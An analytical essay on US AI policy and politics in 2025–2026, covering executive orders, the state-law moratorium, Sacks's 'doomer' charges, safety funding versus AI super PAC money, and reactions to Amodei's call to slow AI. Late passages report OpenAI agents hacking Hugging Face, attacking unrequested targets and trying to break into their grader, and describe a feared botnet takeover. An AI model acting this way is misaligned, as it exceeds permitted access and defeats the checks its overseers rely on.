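Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day in office, according to a US Code note that CounselStack reproduces. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in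 the way of American "dominance" in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

Trump gave two reasons in the new order: existing policies were barriers to innovation, and AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He didn't argue that the safety tests were unnecessary or that anyone had exaggerated the danger.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he said that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". He was accusing them of bad faith, though he didn't say who they were.

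Observers disagreed about whether only the name had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

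The new list of tasks gives both of them some support. The center would still test models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for abilities that could threaten national security. But the department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The list does not include loss of control over AI. With the word "demonstrable", the department made the same demand for evidence that Andreessen and Governor Newsom had made, but in official and much politer language.

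### The Senate and the states

Congress came close to making the largest change of the year, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed the ban as part of Trump's budget bill, with support from Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

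The ban failed because Republicans turned against it. Most Republican governors signed a letter opposing it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that it would weaken state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting, as Inside Privacy recounts. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina dissenting.

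The Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). None of those objections depends on a forecast of extinction, so refuting the doomers would not have answered them. However, one dissenter, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, celebrated the moratorium's removal by writing that "humans are safe for now".

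### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks later the administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*. Most of it concerns faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI and wider use of AI in government. The plan recommends that agencies limit AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, but also says Washington shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws. It proposes removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk.

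The plan's policy chapters, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), don't mention doomers, but they contain several things that people worried about AI had been asking for. The plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on methods of controlling AI systems. It also calls for CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

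Andreessen had dismissed the fear of AI in 2023 partly on the grounds that AI is code that people build and control. Two years later, officials allied with him endorsed a much more cautious account of how well people understand it. They were worried about military reliability, not extinction, but a general who can't predict what a system will do has the same technical problem as a researcher who fears losing control of it. Anthropic, which Sacks would soon accuse of fear-mongering, said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that it was encouraged by the parts on safety testing and security, but wanted stricter export controls and transparency requirements for developers.

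### The December order

Trump turned back to state AI laws in December, with an executive order that the Federal Register (2025) published on the 16th. A president can't repeal a state law, so he used lawsuits and limits on federal funding. The order creates a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and makes states with listed laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The order also starts work on a federal disclosure standard for AI models and on a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

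Trump gave three reasons. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for startups. He also said that some states force developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Finally, he said that some laws reach beyond the borders of the state that passed them, an objection that Andreessen Horowitz's lawyer had raised against SB 1047.

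The order doesn't argue about catastrophe either way. Its closest thing to an insult is Trump's description of Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The word "doomer" doesn't appear, though the drafters were close to people who used it, since Sacks's office had a part in almost every step. Courts may have to judge the order, and an argument about interstate commerce is more useful to a judge than one about the other side's psychology.

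Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He didn't name California's SB 53, but a challenger could try that argument against its requirement that companies publish their safety plans. He also promised that the bill for Congress would spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, one of the subjects over which Blackburn had resisted the ban in the summer.

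The complaint about pessimism came up in discussion of the order. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks defended the order's policy by warning that a "fit of pessimism" could cost America the AI race, as Bove reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (2026).

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Sacks made his most detailed case against the doomers on X on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released its model GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported the post as the view of a White House adviser. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

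Sacks argued that the doomers had been wrong. By his account, they expected a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence. The leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, each improvement would make the next one easier, and it would soon leave every rival behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". If that were happening, he reasoned, one company would hold a growing lead. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores on standard tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things.

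He thought the actual situation was "Goldilocks". Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. This spread out power, which mattered to him because he thought the most likely disaster was an alliance of government and a dominant company to censor and control people. Models also couldn't set their own objectives, and people had to prompt them heavily, check their output and repeat the process to get anything of value. He admitted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

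This is a better argument than calling the fear a cult, because it is based on comparing a forecast with events. It counts against anyone who had predicted that models as capable as GPT-5 would already be improving themselves too fast for competitors to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued that an AI might suddenly gain such a lead, and people who expected this to happen early should have become less confident.

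But the evidence shows only that no take-off had happened by August 2025. Sacks wrote that companies couldn't leapfrog one another if one of them achieved rapid take-off. That is true after a take-off, but they could still leapfrog one another in the years before it. Suppose someone gave a take-off a 10% chance in each of the next ten years. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. After a year without one, the chance over the remaining nine years would be 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. That year should lower the person's estimate a little, but it should lower it much more if they had predicted a take-off in that particular year.

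The argument also leaves out every route to catastrophe that doesn't require a single winner. Developers might fail to give an AI system the goals they intended whether there is one system or five. If rival companies use similar training methods, their systems may well have similar faults, and competition gives each company a reason to spend less time looking for them. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions". Srinivasan assumes that humans will control the AI, which is the point in dispute. Sacks counts cheap open-source models as a benefit, but they would make matters worse if the danger is somebody using AI to build a weapon.

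Sacks then extended the argument from extinction to employment, writing that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". A person can expect mass unemployment without believing in superintelligence, so close competition between AI companies is not evidence about jobs. Lichtenberg countered with a survey in which layoffs jumped by 140% in July 2025, nearly half of them connected with AI and "technological updates", though one month's figures don't prove much either.

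After another year of progress, Sacks's observation about competition still looks right. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the frontier and the best open models are some months behind, so predictions that one company would be far ahead by now were wrong.

Sacks's observation about human supervision is now out of date. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without anyone prompting them at each stage. People still set the overall objective, but agents choose many of the steps, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a task. AI also writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. The process that Sacks said doomers had wrongly predicted, AI helping to make better AI, has therefore partly begun, although it hasn't yet let one company pull far ahead of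 the others. Whether it will is still unknown, and the close race of 2025 was never strong evidence either way.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 the target became a company, Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder and its head of policy, had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Clark compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He also argued that people had to master their fears to understand it.

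Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Krishnan also attacked an "AI safety industrial complex". He said safety groups, traditionally allied with the left, were angry about losing influence and wanted to use California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

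Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, a charge unrelated to AI.

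Anthropic's chief executive replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He didn't name Sacks, and he quoted Vance approvingly on maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, and that the company preferred a single national standard. He said it had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow, and had helped to propose the law's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

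The exemption is the strongest part of this reply. Regulatory capture requires a rule that hurts a company's competitors more than the company. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $7 billion, so SB 53 applied to Anthropic and spared nearly all the startups that Sacks said it was damaging. Amodei slightly overstated this when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest companies, because a few of its duties also apply to smaller developers of frontier models. Anthropic already publishes safety plans, so the law might burden it less than a large rival that doesn't. That would give Anthropic an advantage over companies like Meta and xAI, but not over startups.

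Sacks was right that Anthropic had influenced state law. It was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, and it had repeatedly opposed the federal ban. But his claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is much harder to defend. Wiener had been writing AI safety bills since before Anthropic offered its support, and the one state law that Trump singled out in December dealt with discrimination, which wasn't what Clark feared. Ninety-nine senators had also voted to let the states keep regulating AI.

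"Fear-mongering" could mean that Anthropic's leaders spread a fear they don't feel, or that they exploit a real one. Sacks offered no evidence that Clark was pretending, and Amodei had worried about superintelligence long before he had a company to protect. Amodei's statement is almost entirely about policy and commercial success, and doesn't defend Clark's fear or explain why AI might be dangerous. Readers would have learned little from either man about whether the alarm was justified.

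Sacks denied that he was persecuting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. The Defense Department had also signed an agreement with the company in July worth up to $200 million. In November, Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured, the charge behind the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). He and Amodei were still at odds in August 2026, when Sacks was no longer czar (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

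### Mistaken, self-serving or a cult

The officials' statements of 2025 call fear of AI mistaken and self-serving. Evidence about AI can support or refute the first claim, and evidence about who profits from a rule bears on the second. Calling the people who hold this fear a cult is a separate claim, about how they form beliefs and treat one another.

| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Words | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
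| February | Vance | "hand-wringing about safety" | Mistaken, about priorities |
| February | Vance | Rules may be "for the benefit of the incumbent" | Self-serving |
| June | Lutnick | "under the guise of national security" | Bad faith, closest to self-serving |
| August | Sacks | "The Doomer narratives were wrong" | Mistaken |
| October | Sacks | "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" | Self-serving |
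| October | Krishnan | "AI safety industrial complex" | Self-serving |

Sacks came closest to using the cult label in August, when he wrote of "apocalyptic pronouncements" and quoted Srinivasan's joke about an AI that turns everyone into "pillars of salt", the fate of Lot's wife in Genesis. His argument was about test scores and market share, however, and did not depend on the religious imagery.

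## The charge that donors manufacture the fear

In November 2025, a month after accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, David Sacks criticized the donors behind AI safety in a post on X. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his argument that the public's distrust of AI wasn't organic and that rich effective altruists had paid for it. The alleged sum was $1 billion. Sacks called the donors and the groups they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

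The charge combines three claims: that a few donors fund most of the groups that warn about AI, that these groups act together, and that people distrust AI because of the groups' work. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, one donor might fund many groups that disagree with each other, or the groups might coordinate closely without persuading anyone.

### From Senate offices to a billion dollars

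Journalists had been reporting on the donors for two years. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the influence of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

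Politico also listed some of Open Philanthropy's grants. Nearly $3 million paid for the first Horizon fellows, $15.5 million went to the RAND Corporation and $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", received $5.2 million. These grants total about $121 million, four-fifths of it for CSET. Some of the money had other purposes, such as the $10 million RAND was to spend on biosecurity. CSET said it chose its own research projects.

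The critics in Politico's article had a different worry from Sacks's. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation, and that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Moskovitz. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies most. The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently appeared in the capital, most of them linked to effective altruism.

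Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, used such reports to map hundreds of organisations. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. The Washington Examiner published its own investigation of fellows in government on 6 November 2025, and Roytburg's article appeared four days later. Sacks had cited Weiss-Blatt's research and added the claim that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

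### What the billion counts

Weiss-Blatt explained her total in a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves. Two earlier summaries of public data had come to $500 million and $883 million. Both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She added that sum to each and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which is correct arithmetic apart from some rounding.

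The FLI money makes up a large part of either total, but it is money FLI received rather than grants it made. It came mainly from Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, which was worth much more on paper than a seller could expect to get for it. In the LessWrong discussion of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, one commenter assumed that FLI could turn a gift of about $600 million into $300 million and spread it over ten years, but doubted that it would spend even $30 million in 2024. FLI has also contributed to another fund's grants, so adding gifts received to grants made may count some dollars twice.

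The total covers several years, but Weiss-Blatt's post gave no start or end date, so it is hard to compare with other figures. Roytburg describes it as money to "study or mitigate" the risk, so it covers research as well as persuasion.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means attracting and training people for the field. A billion dollars was therefore a reasonable estimate in 2025 of what the whole movement had ever received, but Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than that in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

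Estimates of Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety vary with what they count as AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a figure of $63.6 million for 2024, well under half of what Open Philanthropy itself reports for its broader category. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the funder's total for AI safety research at $336 million.

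On any of these counts, Weiss-Blatt was right to call Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, gave $13.2 million to AI safety in 2024. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025.

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how much of this money goes to research and how much to advocacy. Coefficient Giving's largest published figures are for technical work, security and training. A grant to study what happens inside an AI model can affect policy, but it is an odd way to frighten the public. Some funders of such work are also unlikely to want to spread fear of AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a £27 million AI alignment research programme whose backers include Amazon Web Services,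 which sells AI to businesses.

Other grants do pay for influence, such as those for the Horizon fellowships and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Tarbell Center pays reporters' salaries at Bloomberg, *TIME*, the *Guardian* and other newsrooms. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

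The sums may soon be far larger. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile article, predicts that well over $100 billion in shares pledged to charity will become available to spend once OpenAI and Anthropic are listed on the stock market. Much of that could go to causes other than AI. The donors would also have little reason to turn the public against AI, since their donations grow when AI companies succeed.

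### Industry money by the same rule

Weiss-Blatt's rule is broad, since it counts both research funding and money that nobody has spent yet. The same rule would count the research budgets of the AI companies on the other side, which are far larger than any donor's. It would be fairer to compare how much each side has raised or spent on politics.

Three months before Sacks's post, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its total receipts at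 $125 million, from the two men, their firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The PAC had paid out about $52 million, mostly to one affiliate that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with Stan's. Subtracting $52 million from $125 million leaves $73 million, but Stan reports that the network ended the election cycle with just over $20 million. The two sources may have counted different committees or dates, so the totals are approximate.

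Meta separately gave $65 million to its own political groups and then took $25 million back, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Meta also reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. That figure covers all subjects, since companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying but not how much of it concerns AI.

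The safety side has political committees too. Public First Action, which calls for AI safeguards, has received $40 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't go to elections. Yet Koltai found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. As a "social welfare" nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check whose money that was. Even if none of it was Anthropic's, a gift that large can free up other money for elections.

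Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates in this election cycle. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, is backed by tech workers and has raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared Leading the Future's money would silence politicians, as he thought the crypto industry's had in 2024.

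| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and grants concerning existential risk from AI | Over $1 billion | No dates given | Weiss-Blatt, in *Test Information Space* |
| Largest donor's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $519 million | 2024 and 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| Election spending by safety groups and donors | $48 million | 2026 cycle, to mid-October | Curi |
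| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | To November 2026 | Koltai |
| Leading the Future, received | $125 million | August 2025 to November 2026 | Koltai |
| Leading the Future, paid out | About $52 million | August 2025 to November 2026 | Koltai |
| Meta's political groups, after refunds | $40 million | 2026 cycle, to October | Anastasakos |

The accelerationists and their allies raised more for politics than the safety side, but the gap in spending was much smaller. The safety side spent more in the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York. Stan reports that Public First put about $15 million behind Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Donors who worry about AI are far ahead only if research funding is included.

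The comparison also depends on which side Anthropic is counted on. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors have given over $180 million to political groups, a total that includes Anthropic's money. Sacks, however, considers Anthropic a leading source of the fear. Campaigners against corporate money and against doomers can therefore both cite Anthropic's $40 million as evidence.

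### Do the groups act together?

Politico found considerable contact between donors, experts and officials. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several people a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and he asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said he asked this because the plan wasn't final, and that funders had no influence on RAND's recommendations. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, also supported licensing and sat on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

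But when Alstott and Matheny were recommending licences, Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed the idea because it looked "like picking winners". If one group had been directing them all, it would probably have settled that disagreement in private. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest. The organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map include university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups, and they can share a donor or a vocabulary without following a common plan.

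Weiss-Blatt's better evidence of planning comes from effective altruists' forums. In her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she quotes a leading effective altruist who recommended in 2011 that a careers organisation talk to the public about "lives saved" and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky described the rest of effective altruism as useful for bringing people to "the actual plot". Another member of the movement wrote in 2018 that its communication somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

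New members who joined to buy mosquito nets might have felt deceived when they learned that the leaders cared more about AI, and with good reason. Weiss-Blatt goes further and says the founders planned from the first day to mislead people, but a selection of forum posts can't establish that. The members she quotes disagreed about how open to be, and a 2019 guide advised effective altruists to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody felt tricked.

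The quotations also fit badly with Sacks's claim. In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that people who supported AI safety should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. If the movement's leaders spent those years talking to the public about malaria, they weren't using them to spread fear of AI.

### Did the money cause the distrust?

If donors manufactured the distrust, there should have been less of it before they spent their money and less in places they didn't reach. It should also centre on the dangers they talk about.

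Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. A year later, when hardly any of the money in the table had been spent, a Pew Research Center survey found that 72% of Americans worried about a future in which machines could do many human jobs. The survey shows that people didn't need a billion-dollar campaign to feel uneasy, though worry about one effect of automation isn't the same as distrust of AI in general.

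For most of the following decade, the donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions, not the public, to take existential risk seriously, and only recently began paying popular video creators, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that received 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration received 1.6 million. Even if every view came from a different American, the two together reached about 1% of the population. Public First Action's $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026) began eight months after Sacks's post.

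Elite persuasion can still reach the public indirectly, most plausibly through news coverage. Newspapers around the world covered the extinction statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had received its $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy months earlier. The donors' influence through this coverage is hard to measure, because many signatories were prominent scientists and executives who could have made news on their own.

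Sacks's evidence was polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that one group of donors caused the gap. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports the same percentages, from an Ipsos survey, along with figures for other countries. Canada was at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, though neither was the main target of a campaign in Washington. Indonesia was at 80% and Thailand at 77%. Optimism seems to be higher in countries where living standards have risen quickly, and in China the state also controls the press. No country is a perfect test, since effective altruists work in Canada and the Netherlands too, and American warnings reach other countries.

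Much of the hostility also concerns things that the donors seldom discuss. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs. Weiss-Blatt has herself written in her newsletter, in an item listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, that years of "human extinction" narratives failed to resonate with the public.

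Her claim is slightly overstated, because polls find that many Americans see some risk of extinction. But if she is even partly right, the donors' main message can't have caused most of the distrust.

Andrew Ng's version of the charge allows for this. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says that his side beat back the argument about extinction a couple of years ago, and that opponents of AI now use more effective messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children. Weiss-Blatt says that safety organisations test how their messages affect people of different ages and parties. Most campaigns do the same, and the testing shows what the organisations want to achieve. People who live beside a building site can object to it without hearing from a donor, so to show that donors caused the opposition to data centers, Ng or Sacks would need evidence that donors paid for it or that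 it grew fastest where the donors' messages appeared.

Election advertising is also unlikely to have caused the fear. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that the ads funded by AI money often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded ads promoting a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican whom the ad called a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees also changed how they portrayed Trump to suit the audience.

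Some critics blame the industry instead. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by demanding more research, but thinks AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. This account has the same weakness as Sacks's, because a motive for spreading fear isn't evidence that the fear spread for that reason. But it does include company leaders and their staff, whom Sacks's account mostly leaves out. They have been warning about AI in public, and they get more attention than a think tank.

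### Concentration and disclosure

The first part of the charge is largely correct. A few donors pay for much of the work on AI risk, and one pays for far more than the others. Politico reported that CSET's funding came almost entirely from Open Philanthropy. A researcher who depends on one donor may avoid conclusions the donor would dislike, even if nobody asks for that. More independent funding, including from governments, would help.

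The complaint about disclosure is fair too. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Senators can choose to employ a Horizon fellow, but voters should be able to find out who pays the fellow's salary, and readers should know who pays a journalist's. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. He argued that Congress lacks staff who understand technology and needs them partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. That may be a good reason to have the fellows, but Horizon should still be clear about their funding.

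The same standard applies to the accelerationists. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Knowing who paid for a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". A sceptic can ask for the data from a donor-funded experiment in which an AI system deceives its overseers, and repeat the experiment with other funding.

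## Fear of AI as a hoax and an alien ideology

In 2025 US officials mostly called fear of AI mistaken or self-serving. In September 2026 President Trump called it a hoax, and the Defense Department contrasted the philosophy it blamed for the fear with "Americanism". Both statements came within about a week of a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon explained his resignation in a series of posts in the second week of September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal. Within days one post had more than 150 million views. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*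 that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded on Thursday 10 September at a defence industry conference. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and that "fear of data centers, fear of change" had come together in "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with government could deal with the harms. He was still making the charge of 2025, that worried people were wrong, and didn't accuse anyone of lying or disloyalty.

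On Saturday Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

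Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the danger from such weak models. He proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators the access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

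*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

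Some investors saw the call for a slowdown in AI development as a power grab. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

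### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump was in Ireland that weekend, and on Sunday he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. On Monday 14 September he published six posts on his Truth Social network, most of them in the vocabulary he uses for political enemies. AFP quotes him as saying he was "breaking another Hoax", the claim that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into American cities. He called the opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy", and the opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He said Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

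Trump compared the fear to the investigation into his links with Russia, to warnings about climate change and to his two impeachments. Basu reported that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the "All-In" podcast's summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told thousands of executives, investors and founders that the robots would not take over. Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

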